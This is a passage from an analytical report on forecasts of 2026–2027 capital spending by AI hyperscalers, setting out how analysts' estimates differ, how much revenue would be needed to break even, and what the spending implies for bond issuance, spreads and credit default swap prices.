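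| TrendForce | 14 October | Nine | $1.53 trillion | 60% | $1.31–1.37 trillion |

Only the Bloomberg and Goldman totals are directly comparable, so the last column adjusts the others. Including Oracle would add $80–115 billion to Jefferies' total if Oracle kept spending $20–28.5 billion a quarter. Removing SpaceX barely changes S&P's total, since Sheridan at Goldman expects SpaceX to spend only $31 billion in 2026 and 2027 combined.

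TrendForce's total includes four Chinese companies, whose 2027 spending can be estimated in two ways. The first is to subtract the American five's 2026 guidance of $820 billion from TrendForce's $957 billion, which leaves $137 billion for the Chinese four. If their spending grows by 60%, the rate for the whole group, it will reach about $220 billion in 2027, leaving $1.31 trillion for the American five. The second starts from 2025, when TrendForce's growth rates imply that the nine companies spent $465 billion, $49 billion more than Vanguard's total for the American five. At the group's growth rates, that $49 billion becomes about $160 billion in 2027, leaving $1.37 trillion for the American five. TrendForce's published 2027 total is $330 billion above Goldman's, but the difference falls to $110–170 billion without the Chinese companies.

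JPMorgan's June forecast of more than $1.1 trillion is harder to compare with the others, because the report of it did not name the companies included. It implies growth of at least 69%, more than any forecast in the table. That growth rate is a poor guide to 2027, because JPMorgan's 2026 estimate of $650 billion was unusually low.

### How the forecasters reach their totals

A consensus forecast combines analysts' estimates for individual companies. An analyst who covers Amazon, for example, forecasts demand for its cloud services, estimates how much capacity it will have to build and derives a capex figure from that. Data firms then average the analysts' figures for each company and add up the averages. This method uses the most company detail, but guidance usually covers only the current year, and analysts tend to assume that growth will slow after that. In June, the consensus was that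 growth would fall from 84% in 2026 to 22% in 2027, which put 2027 capex at $920 billion, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*.

Hammond's team at Goldman called this too conservative on 12 June and based its own estimate on GDP instead. During the railway and automobile booms, the extra investment had reached 2–3% of GDP. The team calculated that if AI infrastructure investment reached the same share, hyperscaler capex would be about $1.1 trillion in 2027, 45% more than in 2026.

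The comparison is only rough. US GDP is about $32 trillion, so 2–3% of it is $640–960 billion. If "extra" means spending above the $154 billion of 2023, before most of the boom, total capex would be about $790 billion to $1.11 trillion. Goldman's figure would be at the top of that range, and the $920 billion that Hammond's team rejected would be near the middle. The historical comparison therefore supports a boom of about this size, but not Goldman's number over the consensus.

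By September, the consensus for 2027 had reached $1.1 trillion, matching Goldman's base case from June. Hammond had correctly predicted that other analysts would raise their forecasts, but the companies have not yet spent the money. His team wrote in the September note quoted by 东方财富网 that capex at the consensus level would be a larger share of GDP than in any technology boom since the railways of the late 19th century. The automobile boom is therefore no longer a precedent for the forecasts.

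Goldman's June note also gave an upper limit of $1.4 trillion, or growth of 89%. The team estimated this from the companies' operating cash flow and the amount that investors in investment-grade debt could lend. It is a limit on funding, so it does not depend on how much computing capacity customers want. Higher interest rates would lower it, while more share sales or private loans would raise it.

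TrendForce, which tracks equipment, expects the world's server makers to sell more than $1 trillion of servers in 2027, including nearly $920 billion of AI servers, over 90% more than in 2026. In October it raised its growth forecast for the nine companies' capex from 50% to 60%, which adds about $96 billion. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) gives three reasons: complete systems will cost more, component shortages are raising quoted prices, and some suppliers want payment in advance. None of these gives the companies more computing capacity. Advance payments may even reduce spending in later years, since a company that pays in 2027 for servers arriving in 2028 will have less to pay in 2028.

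Sheridan's team at Goldman also estimated spending from chip companies' guidance, such as Broadcom's statement that its customers would install 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in fiscal 2027 and 20 gigawatts in fiscal 2028. Zhang reports that the team puts AI infrastructure spending at about $1.3 trillion in 2027, up about 60%, and about $2.0 trillion in 2028. These totals include buyers other than the hyperscalers but leave out the hyperscalers' non-AI spending. The 2027 growth rate matches TrendForce's, but this is weak confirmation because both forecasts depend on what the same few suppliers expect to sell.

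Some figures in the supply estimate are hard to reconcile. Zhang gives spending growth of 42% for 2028, but a rise from $1.3 trillion to $2.0 trillion is 54%. The estimate puts new capacity at 20 gigawatts in 2026, 35 in 2027 and 57 in 2028. Spending per gigawatt would therefore fall from about $41 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2028. Yet Nvidia expects its revenue per gigawatt to rise from about $25 billion with its Blackwell systems to about $40 billion with their successor, Rubin. A larger share of cheaper chips could explain the difference. Otherwise, either the spending forecast is too low or the capacity forecast is too high.

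### How fast spending would have to grow

The five companies spent about $239 billion in the September quarter of 2026, and their guidance implies about $240 billion in the December quarter. The table shows how much they would have to increase spending in each quarter of 2027 to reach a given total for the year.

| Total for 2027 | Average quarter | Growth each quarter | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
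| $960 billion | $240 billion | None | $240 billion |
| $1.1 trillion | $275 billion | 5.5% | $297 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $300 billion | 9% | $340 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | $325 billion | 12.5% | $384 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | $350 billion | 16% | $430 billion |

Even if quarterly spending stopped growing now, total spending would be 17% higher in 2027 than in 2026, because spending was so much lower in early 2026. Quarterly spending would have to fall for the 2027 total to match the June consensus of $920 billion. Jefferies' forecast of $870 billion assumes almost no growth from the current level. It averages about $218 billion a quarter, and the four companies it covers spent $210 billion in the September quarter.

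Goldman's forecast of $1.2 trillion for 2027 implies that spending will grow 9% a quarter. That would be a marked slowdown, since the five companies increased spending by 24% in the June quarter and 27% in the September quarter. They would still spend $340 billion in the last quarter of 2027, more than twice what they spent in the first quarter of 2026.

These rates depend on the starting point. If the five companies spend $253 billion in the last quarter of 2026, the top of what their guidance implies, their spending has to grow only 7% a quarter to reach Goldman's forecast. If they spend $225 billion, it has to grow 12%. The quarterly figures also include some finance leases, so meeting a forecast that counts only cash would take about $40 billion a year more spending than the table suggests.

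The forecasts are further apart for 2028. The Bloomberg consensus implies spending of about $1.14 trillion, up around 6% from 2027, while Hammond's team expects $1.4 trillion, up 12%. In the team's forecast, growth slows from nearly 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027, but spending still rises by about $430 billion in 2027, compared with $400 billion in 2026. The increase then shrinks to about $150 billion in 2028.

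### Backlogs, shortages and past underestimates

The companies have already sold much of the capacity they are building. By the end of June 2026, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a combined backlog (contracted sales not yet delivered) of about $1.69 trillion, 152% more than a year earlier. Zhang reports that executives at all three told investors a lack of computing capacity was limiting sales and was a main reason for raising capex.

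A large backlog makes a sudden stop in construction unlikely, because the companies have to build data centers to fulfill the contracts. It is weaker evidence for any particular spending total, because the contracts run for years. Zhao adds that the $1.69 trillion backlog includes some commitments for things other than cloud services, and a considerable part of it comes from a few AI laboratories. These laboratories can pay only as long as investors keep funding them. If one of them ran short of money, both the backlog and capex could fall.

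The companies' own orders are firmer evidence. They are part of the $1.57 trillion of purchase commitments that Moody's counted in September. A company can delay some deliveries or negotiate its way out of an order, but its contracts make it harder to cut 2027 spending.

Forecasts have also been far too low before. The consensus for the five companies' combined capex in 2026 and 2027 rose 66%, from $1.14 trillion at the start of 2026 to $1.89 trillion by September. A reader could therefore reasonably adjust the latest consensus upward, as Goldman does.

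How much to add to the forecasts is less clear. Analysts previously expected growth to slow too soon, but they have partly corrected this by raising their forecast for 2027 growth from 22% in June to 39% at the end of July. Higher memory prices also caused part of the earlier underestimate, and they would have to rise again to cause another. Hammond's team expects smaller surprises, according to Jiemian.

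Goldman also thinks its forecast is closer than the consensus to what fund managers expect. If so, lenders may already be pricing in about $1.2 trillion. Spending $100 billion above the consensus would then move bond prices less than the gap suggests.

### Cash, power and doubts about returns

Spending is growing much faster than the cash that pays for it. 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026) reports calculations by the Chinese broker CSC Financial that the four largest companies' cash capex rose 108% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow rose only 10.4%. Their combined free cash flow was minus $25 billion, and only Microsoft still covered its spending from operations.

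The funding limit in Goldman's June note has therefore become a practical concern for the group. S&P expects free cash flow to be negative at all six companies in its forecast in 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until 2029. That looks too pessimistic for Microsoft, which had $19.6 billion of free cash flow in the June quarter alone, unless S&P also subtracts leases when it calculates free cash flow.

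Slow construction could also limit spending. Sheridan estimates that 35 gigawatts of new AI capacity will be added in 2027, roughly the output of 35 nuclear reactors and 15 gigawatts more than in 2026. Microsoft, one of the largest builders, added one gigawatt in the June quarter of 2026, and late deliveries held back its spending the following quarter.

More expensive parts raise capex, but a power shortage can lower it, because a company may put off buying servers for a building that has no electricity. TrendForce's October revision includes the effect of higher part prices, but the reported reasons for it don't include building delays. A forecast based on supplier orders could easily be too high in a year when power is the main constraint, because chips can leave the factory on time before there is a building with the power to run them.

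There was little evidence in the first half of 2026 that customers earned much from AI. 龙 reports from Hammond's June note that about 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity on their first-quarter earnings calls, but only 11% gave a number for a specific use and 2% gave one for the effect on profit. Workers estimated that AI had made them 2.2% more productive, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Uber used up its AI budget for the year in one quarter, which is good for cloud revenue if Uber increases the budget but bad if it limits use.

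The picture was somewhat better by September. At its technology conference that month, Goldman saw companies moving from AI trials to regular use, according to Zhang. They were also paying more attention to what they got for each token, the unit of text by which AI providers usually charge. Customers who see a return are more likely to renew their contracts, but they may also buy fewer tokens for the same work.

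Slow productivity growth is unlikely to reduce capex much in 2027, because the companies have already ordered much of the equipment and sold much of the capacity. It is a bigger threat to forecasts for 2028 and later. S&P assumes that revenue growth will pick up in 2028 while capex growth slows, so weak demand that year would hurt revenue just when lenders expect it to improve.

### Whether $300 billion a year would cover the cost

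In the September note, Hammond estimated that the five companies would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year over the next few years to break even on their investment. News reports on the same day also gave a figure of $1.42 trillion, which comes from Sheridan's separate note. That figure is a three-year total for 2028 to 2030, covers six companies including SpaceX, and includes a profit.

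Sheridan's team estimated that the companies would spend $1.73 trillion on AI in 2026 and 2027, and asked how much revenue they would need to earn a 15% return on it. The team assumed that 70% of the spending goes to chips, servers and networking equipment that last five years, and 30% to land and buildings that last 15. It also assumed that each gigawatt of capacity costs $42 billion to build and $836 million a year to run, so the spending would pay for about 41 gigawatts. These assumptions are enough to calculate the required revenue.

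| Yearly cost or profit | Calculation | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Wear on chips and servers | $1.21 trillion over 5 years | 242 |
| Wear on land and buildings | $518 billion over 15 years | 35 |
| Power, staff and maintenance | 41 gigawatts at $836 million | 34 |
| **Revenue needed to break even** | | **311** |
| Profit before tax for a 15% return | | 164 |
| **Revenue needed for a 15% return** | | **475** |

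Three years at $475 billion come to the $1.42 trillion in the reports. Goldman's own figure for a return of zero is $908 billion over three years, or $303 billion a year, which is almost the same as Hammond's $300 billion. The two notes are therefore compatible. Hammond estimates the revenue the companies need to get their money back, while Sheridan includes a reasonable profit.

This break-even calculation leaves out interest, so breaking even would not satisfy a lender. If the companies borrowed a third of the $1.73 trillion at 5.5%, they would owe about $32 billion a year in interest on top of the $300 billion.

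The result depends most on how long the chips last. Zhao writes that some skeptics think three years is more realistic than five, since Nvidia brings out a new generation every year. Annual depreciation would then rise from $242 billion to about $403 billion, and break-even revenue would rise to about $470 billion, which would give a 15% return if the chips lasted five years. Amazon expects its servers and networking equipment to last five or six years and to pay for themselves in about three, so by its own estimate it would make no profit on them if they lasted only three.

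Sheridan's team also applied its 15% return to a fairly small base, the average annual spending of $863 billion, which is half of the $1.73 trillion the companies invest. Applying it to the full amount would raise the revenue needed to about $640 billion a year. The smaller base is partly justified because the equipment loses value as it ages. But by the middle of 2029, the companies would have written off only about 40% of the investment, leaving more than $1 trillion on which to earn a return.

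Another weak point is the assumed cost of $42 billion per gigawatt. Goldman's assumptions leave about $29 billion of that for computing equipment, but a gigawatt of Rubin systems would bring Nvidia alone about $40 billion. A higher cost would hardly change the total revenue needed, but that revenue would have to come from fewer gigawatts. At $51 billion per gigawatt, the top of the range Goldman tested, each gigawatt would have to bring in about $14 billion a year instead of $11.6 billion.

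Current prices leave room for such errors. Morgan Stanley assumes that a gigawatt of rented AI chips brings in about $22.9 billion a year, nearly twice the revenue needed for Goldman's 15% return. Even if the chips lasted only three years, a 15% return would require only about $15 billion a year. The danger is that prices will fall as more capacity opens. Reports disagree about where prices are heading. Zhang writes that the three big cloud companies have raised prices for several services, while Zhao sees continuing downward pressure on the price of computing.

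The backlog offers some reassurance. Goldman calculates that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet together need about $1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030 to earn a 15% return, which equals 59% of their current backlog. The share is 40% for Microsoft, 68% for Amazon and 78% for Alphabet. But the companies will collect some of the backlog before 2028 and some after 2030, and part of it will pay for data centers they built before 2026, so the backlog covers less of the required revenue than these percentages suggest.

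Goldman's calculation also leaves out leases and data centers that separate companies own, although the hyperscalers will need revenue to pay for those too.

Sheridan's team expects another $4.14 trillion of capex from 2028 to 2030. Applying the same ratio of revenue to spending, Zhao estimates that this would require a further $3.4 trillion of revenue. Peter Berezin of BCA Research, an investment-research firm, has suggested that the industry might need as much as $10 trillion of AI revenue a year to justify continued spending at current levels. Zhao does not explain how Berezin arrived at that figure, which is more than 20 times the $475 billion in Goldman's calculation, so its assumptions must be very different. The companies' plans to keep investing matter to a lender because the $300 billion covers only two years of investment.

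### Forecasts made in October and November

Late in October, Bank of America estimated spending on cloud infrastructure at about $510 billion in 2025 and about $1 trillion in 2026. EconoTimes' *Bank of America Sees Cloud Spending Near $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adds that the bank considered a 37% increase possible in 2027, which would bring the total to about $1.37 trillion. The 2026 figure is well above the guidance from the usual five companies, so the bank must be counting more companies or more types of spending.

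金融界's *美银：2026年全球数据中心支出预计达1万亿美元 2028年翻倍至2.1万亿* (2026) also gives 37%, but as the average yearly growth of the worldwide data center market from 2025 to 2030. If both articles describe the same market, EconoTimes may have mistaken this five-year average for a one-year forecast. 金融界 also reports Bank of America's forecasts for that market, which are $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion in 2028. Steady growth between those two years would be 45% a year and would put the market at about $1.45 trillion in 2027.

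Goldman's forecasts changed more visibly in their timing than in their total for the five companies. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *Hatzius Sees Largest Year-over-Year Change in Hyperscaler GDP Share in Q4* (2026) reported that Goldman economist Jan Hatzius expected hyperscaler investment as a share of GDP to show its largest yearly increase in the fourth quarter. Three weeks later, the bank's outlook for 2027 placed the largest increase in the first half of that year. The bank may not have changed its view, because the later forecast covers all AI investment and the earlier one covers only the hyperscalers.

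Both forecasts concern the pace of growth, and spending can keep rising long after that pace has peaked. If investment goes from 1% of GDP to 2% and then to 2.5%, the first increase is the largest, but spending is highest at the end. *Goldman Sachs sieht KI-Investitionstempo 2027 am Gipfel*, published by the German site finanzen.net on 20 November, likewise reports that AI spending continues to rise while its growth flattens.

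The November outlook also contains a new total that readers could confuse with Hammond's. EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) gives worldwide AI investment of $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027, an increase of 64%. Goldman's earlier worldwide estimate for 2026 was $1 trillion, so the bank had become more optimistic about AI investment overall. But the $1.8 trillion covers all companies and countries, so it does not mean that Goldman added $600 billion to its hyperscaler forecast.

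After the US midterm elections, Goldman's strategists suggested that technology companies might bring investment forward into 2027 to use current permitting rules before the government changes them, according to 金融界's *高盛：美国中期选举结果或推动科技企业资本开支提速至2027年* (2026). This would raise capex in 2027 and probably lower it in later years. The report gives no estimate of the amount.

The companies' autumn results also matter for 2027 because late deliveries, like those behind Microsoft's $5 billion cut, move spending from 2026 into 2027. Spending could therefore fall short in 2026 and be higher in 2027.

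Oracle's guidance implies that it will spend about $20.5–22 billion a quarter from September until May 2027, at least a fifth less than it spent from June to August. Oracle exceeded its forecast for the previous year, so its lenders have reason to treat the new one as a minimum.

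## Turning spending estimates into expected borrowing

Goldman's forecast for 2027 capex is $120 billion above the Bloomberg consensus. A lender cannot simply add that difference to expected bond sales, because the companies also pay for capex with cash from operations, savings and share sales, and they borrow for other purposes.

### The funding equation

Over a year, the cash a company pays out has to equal the cash it brings in plus any savings it uses up. That gives an equation for borrowing:

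**New borrowing = capex + dividends + share buybacks + debt repayments − operating cash flow − cash drawn down − other finance**

Other finance includes money from selling shares or assets. Capex here means cash capex, which excludes assets acquired under finance leases because the leases themselves fund them. Debt repayments include principal payments on existing finance leases, and outgoings also include the price of any acquisitions.

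Suppose a company has $120 billion of operating cash flow and spends $130 billion on capex. It also pays $12 billion in dividends, buys back $10 billion of shares and repays $8 billion of old bonds, so it needs $160 billion, or $40 billion more than its operating cash flow. If it uses $5 billion of savings and sells $10 billion of new shares, it has to borrow the remaining $25 billion, even though its free cash flow is only $10 billion below zero. Its gross issuance, meaning all the bonds it sells, is $25 billion. Its net issuance is $17 billion, after subtracting the $8 billion of bonds it repays.

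Capex alone reveals little about borrowing, as shown by Goldman's July estimates for the five hyperscalers, which Murugaboopathy (2026) reported for Reuters. The bank expected capex of about $750 billion in 2026 and operating cash flow of $778 billion, leaving $28 billion of free cash flow. It also expected the companies to sell about $250 billion of bonds. Before counting money from share sales, about $278 billion would therefore have to go to dividends, buybacks, repayments, acquisitions or savings.

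Adding the companies' cash flows together also hides some of the need to borrow. If Microsoft had $40 billion to spare and Oracle were $40 billion short, their combined free cash flow would be zero, but Oracle would still have to find $40 billion. In May, Quartz reported that Bank of America expected Oracle's free cash flow to stay negative until 2029. UBS expected capex to take close to 100% of the group's operating cash flow in 2026, compared with a ten-year average of 40%.

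Companies can also borrow well before they spend. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) cites a filing in which Alphabet reported issuing $45 billion of dollar bonds and $35.8 billion in other currencies. With its $84.75 billion share deal, the total is about $166 billion, more than the $132 billion it spent on capex in the first nine months of the year. Its operations also produced cash, so unless much of the share money had yet to arrive, Alphabet must have saved a good part of what it raised or used it for something else. Money from bonds sold in 2026 may therefore pay for data centers in 2027.

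### Arete's $600 billion gap

According to Saxena, the $600 billion gap that Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research projected in September covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft through 2028 and assumes $1.8 trillion of capex.

The gap is $200 billion a year if the period starts in 2026 and $300 billion a year if it starts in 2027. The later start fits the companies' plans better. They expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, so a 2026 start would leave only about $535 billion for each of the next two years. A 2027 start gives spending of $900 billion a year.

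The cash side is harder to explain. Fontanelli's figures imply that the four companies will generate $1.2 trillion over two years, or $600 billion a year, well below the $778 billion that Goldman expected for the five companies in 2026 alone. He may have counted only the established businesses, in which case AI revenue would fill part of the funding gap. The gap also excludes dividends, buybacks and debt repayments, which would add to borrowing. His estimate is a reasonable warning about the size of the shortfall but a poor forecast of bond sales.

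*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) forecasts that the hyperscalers' free cash flow will reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. Brill runs investment-grade portfolios at the fund manager Invesco. If the forecast assumes consensus capex, spending at Goldman's level would increase the 2027 shortfall to about $320 billion.

### What another $120 billion of capex would add to bond sales

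Goldman expects the hyperscalers' gross debt issuance to reach a record $420 billion in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, according to a Reuters report of 22 September. If the companies borrowed all of the $120 billion difference between Goldman's capex forecast and the consensus, the extra debt would equal 29% of that issuance.

| Share of the $120 billion borrowed | Extra borrowing | Compared with $420 billion | Issuance if capex matches the consensus |
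|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $120 billion | 29% | $300 billion |
| 67% | $80 billion | 19% | $340 billion |
| 50% | $60 billion | 14% | $360 billion |
| 35% | $42 billion | 10% | $378 billion |

The last column subtracts the extra borrowing from $420 billion because Goldman's issuance forecast almost certainly includes it already. In July, the bank expected debt issuance to equal around 35% of capex in 2027, and $420 billion is exactly 35% of $1.2 trillion. The 60% growth rate implies about $262 billion of issuance in 2026, or about a third of $800 billion, which is also the share Goldman gave in July. Adding $120 billion to the $420 billion would count the same borrowing twice.

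The 35% is an average for all capex, and the companies would probably borrow a larger share of any extra spending. Data centers that open late in 2027 will earn little that year, so operating cash flow would hardly rise, and companies dislike cutting dividends. Most of the extra money would therefore have to come from bonds, savings or new shares. A bond share of half or two thirds seems more realistic than 35%. Oracle is an exception when its customers pay for equipment in advance, because their payments raise its operating cash flow along with its capex.

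The consensus has also moved. Jiemian's late-September figure, rounded to $1.1 trillion, would reduce the 2027 difference to $100 billion, or 24% of the issuance Goldman expects. If hyperscalers borrowed 50% of their spending, that difference would amount to about $50 billion of bonds, or two sales the size of Alphabet's in August.

The Straits Times wrote in October that Goldman expected tech-sector borrowing to rise to $1.2 trillion in 2027. That figure is almost certainly Goldman's capex forecast mislabeled as borrowing, because two weeks earlier the bank had forecast borrowing of $420 billion, about a third as much.

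Borrowing can fall short of forecasts even when spending is higher than expected. Early in 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated that hyperscalers would issue $400 billion of bonds that year, according to The Standard's *Alphabets debt raise fuels forecasts for record year in corporate bond sales* (2026). The five companies then raised their capex plans several times, yet by the end of November they had sold only about $265 billion of bonds. Alphabet's share sale and the separate companies that borrow to build data centers probably explain part of the difference. Morgan Stanley may also have counted more borrowers than these five.

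### Why totals of bond sales disagree

Even past borrowing is hard to measure. Baynes counted $132 billion of bond sales by the five hyperscalers from January through July 2026. In early September, Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge* reported a total of $223 billion, citing Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies. Bond sales in August do not account for the $91 billion difference.

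Most of the difference comes from currencies. Vanguard's notes describe the $132 billion as US issuance, and Brill's figures for each company confirm that this means dollar bonds. The table also includes Microsoft's October sale, which Brill leaves out.

| Bonds sold in 2026, $ billion | In dollars | In other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | 36 | 99 |
| Alphabet | 45 | 35 | 80 |
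| Meta | 25 | | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | | 25 |
| Microsoft | 25 | | 25 |
| **Five companies** | **183** | **71** | **254** |

Without Microsoft, the dollar column comes to $158 billion. Subtracting the $25 billion of dollar bonds that Alphabet sold in August leaves $133 billion, which is almost exactly Vanguard's total for the end of July.

Wood's $223 billion seems to be an update of a Reuters count. Using data from LSEG, a financial-data company, Murugaboopathy found that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had issued about $194 billion of debt up to 7 July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Wood used the same 2025 figure and put Alphabet's August borrowing at $29 billion, which brings the $194 billion to $223 billion.

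| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Vanguard's total to 31 July, in dollars | 132 |
| Bonds in other currencies | About 62 |
| **Reuters' total to 7 July** | **194** |
| Alphabet's sales in August | 29 |
| **Wood's total in early September** | **223** |

The reconciliation assumes that the companies sold few bonds between 7 and 31 July. The $62 billion is also plausible by itself, since Brill's later count of bond sales in other currencies is $71 billion, including Alphabet's August sales abroad.

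A growth rate is accurate only if both totals count the same bonds. Wood's $223 billion for 2026 is 106% above the $108 billion for 2025. Comparing it with Vanguard's $93 billion for 2025 would overstate growth at 140%, because Vanguard's total excludes bonds in euros, pounds and other currencies, while Wood's includes them.

Other differences arise because the totals count different companies. TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026) counts $244 billion up to 9 July for the four companies in the Reuters total plus Nvidia and SpaceX, so those two had sold about $50 billion. Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) reports that Nvidia set out to raise $20 billion of this in June, in its first bond sale since 2021. S&P Global's total of $225 billion to midyear, reported by Fortune, also includes "related entities" such as Nvidia. It happens to be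 close to Wood's $223 billion, but it covers more companies and fewer months.

S&P considered these borrowers on pace to issue $400 billion in 2026. A pace is a weak forecast for bonds because companies sell them in a few very large batches. S&P's growth rate of 973.7% implies that the same group issued only $21 billion in the first half of 2025, so most of that year's borrowing came in the second half. In 2026, no highly rated hyperscaler sold an investment-grade bond in the United States between Alphabet's sale on 6 August and Microsoft's at the end of October, according to 华尔街见闻's *微软时隔逾九年重返美国高评级债市* (2026).

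Some totals also count other kinds of debt. The Straits Times put borrowing by the whole tech sector at around $500 billion from January to September, more than twice Wood's total. Baynes reports full-year estimates for AI-related debt of $300–570 billion, which include chipmakers, data center developers and utilities. J.P. Morgan listed 31 AI and data center borrowers by August. A broad total may be right for judging the AI boom as a whole, but it is a poor guide to how many more bonds Amazon will sell.

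Headlines can also be misleading about currency. Three headlines in November gave about $6 billion for Alphabet. Kitson's *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (2026) describes a €6 billion sale, worth roughly $7 billion. AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) gives early orders in Singapore dollars, worth about US$5 billion, and orders usually exceed the amount sold. Reuters' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026) reports the amount raised in Canadian dollars, equal to US$4.19 billion.

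Gross and net borrowing have so far been close. Brill estimates that hyperscaler debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, about the value of the bonds the companies sold over that period. They have therefore repaid little, or have replaced the bonds they repaid with other debt. The gap between gross and net borrowing will widen as the short-dated bonds from 2025 and 2026 fall due.

### The bond market in September

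By September, lenders were demanding higher spreads from AI borrowers than from the investment-grade market as a whole. Reuters reported on 22 September that Goldman put the average spread on AI-related issuers at around 115 basis points, compared with 78 for the wider market.

The 37-point gap overstates how much more an AI company paid than a similar borrower. Longer bonds generally have wider spreads, and hyperscalers have sold many of them. Murugaboopathy's median spreads for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in 2026 are 40 basis points for bonds of two to four years, 60 for five to seven years and 118 for more than 20 years. A group with many thirty-year bonds would have a wider average spread than the market even if lenders thought the group was equally safe. Goldman's AI group may also include weaker companies than these four.

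A comparison with 2025 avoids this problem. The median spread had risen by about 10 basis points at each of those maturities, and the median concession on new bonds had risen from 2.25 basis points to 12.

Existing lenders had already lost money. On 28 July, 78 of the 91 hyperscaler bonds issued in 2026 with usable prices had higher yields than when the companies sold them, and the median rise was 22 basis points. Higher government bond yields may have caused part of the rise. But the fund manager Sage Advisory found that Amazon's $25 billion sale in July alone added about 20 basis points to the spread of a 30-year bond it had issued earlier in the year. That lowers the bond's price by almost 3%, or about half a year's interest.

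Alphabet had to offer a large concession to complete its August bond sale, according to a research note from the bank BNY that Reuters cited. Yet *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026) reports about $115 billion of demand for the $25 billion of bonds, 4.6 times the amount on offer.

The insurance broker Aon received almost the same ratio in September, when investors placed $65 billion of orders, 4.8 times the $13.5 billion it was borrowing to pay for an acquisition. But Aon cut the spread on its 30-year bonds by 35 basis points during the sale, while Alphabet attracted its orders partly by paying more. Orders measure demand at the price on offer, so two sales with similar ratios can differ greatly in what they cost the borrower.

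Order books are more useful for following one company over time. Amazon's order book fell from about 3.4 times the amount on offer in March to around 1.6 times in July. The asset manager Apollo found that the average for hyperscalers fell from nearly five times in February to below two in July.

Spreads wider by 37 basis points would add about $1.6 billion a year to the interest on $420 billion of bonds, which is small compared with capex of $1.2 trillion. The companies could easily decide to build as much anyway, so lenders cannot count on higher yields to slow the supply of bonds.

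### How expected supply raises yields

Suppose an investor can buy a 30-year hyperscaler bond today at a spread of 118 basis points or keep the money in government bonds for six months until the company sells another. The spread on the next bond is equally likely to be the same or 20 basis points wider.

By waiting, the investor gains an average of 10 basis points of yield, worth about 1.4% of the bond's price over 30 years, but gives up half a year of the 118-point spread, which costs about 0.6%. Waiting therefore leaves the investor 0.8% ahead, so the company has to offer about 6 basis points more today to make the sale. If the next spread might be 40 basis points wider instead of 20, the company has to offer about 16 more, even though nobody in the example expects it to miss a payment.

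These amounts are similar to the median concession of 12 basis points in 2026. They are also why lenders care about forecasts for 2027. If capex is closer to $1.2 trillion than $1.08 trillion, the next bond sale will probably be larger or come sooner, so investors have more reason to wait.

Limits on how much of one company's debt a fund can hold have the same effect. Once a fund reaches its limit, the company has to find another buyer, who may want a higher yield. Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters that some institutions were close to their limits after adding the debt of data center vehicles that the same companies support. Other investors had room but preferred to save it for later debt sales at wider spreads.

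Unexpected bond sales make the problem worse. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors pointed out that investors can plan for large borrowing when managers give clear guidance, but a surprise sale a few months after the last one damages confidence. The standfirst of *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) likewise reports that credit strategists blame "poorly telegraphed" borrowing for part of the strain. In August, Alphabet announced that it would sell bonds in the United States twice a year. A regular timetable should reduce the extra yield that investors demand for uncertainty, though not the amount Alphabet needs to borrow.

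### Supply or credit quality

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, thinks lenders are worried about more than the number of bonds. His main evidence is the price of credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, quoted in basis points of the amount insured, and is compensated if the company defaults. In a mid-September blog post, which *Chief Investment Officer* quoted, Slok pointed out that the fees had risen for hyperscalers but not for banks, although banks issue more bonds than any other industry. He concluded that the market was repricing "hyperscaler credit fundamentals".

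Banks' steady fees are good evidence that a large but predictable supply of bonds doesn't raise fees, but they don't rule out an effect from a sudden increase like the hyperscalers'. Banks sell many bonds every year, and investors have long planned for them. Hyperscalers' bond sales roughly doubled in a year, and investors did not know when the next sale would come.

In a July post, Slok had allowed a larger role for supply (Apollo, 2026). He attributed the rising fees partly to doubts about whether AI investment would pay off quickly enough, and partly to questions about how the companies would finance it and at what spread.

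The fees also seem too large to reflect default risk alone. At the end of October, insuring Meta's debt cost 116 basis points a year and insuring Oracle's cost about 275, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). If the fees cover only expected losses, and lenders recover 40% after a default, Meta has a 9% chance of defaulting within five years and Oracle a 21% chance. Meta's figure is hard to reconcile with what portfolio managers told Reuters, which was that they were not concerned about default. Part of the fee probably compensates sellers of the insurance for the risk of price swings. Lenders who already hold too much of Meta's debt may also be bidding up the price of insurance.

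Slok's argument is stronger for Oracle, whose lenders have good reason to ask whether it can carry more debt. Its rating is one step above junk, its free cash flow is negative, and the cost of insuring its debt more than tripled between September 2025 and May 2026, according to the bank MUFG.

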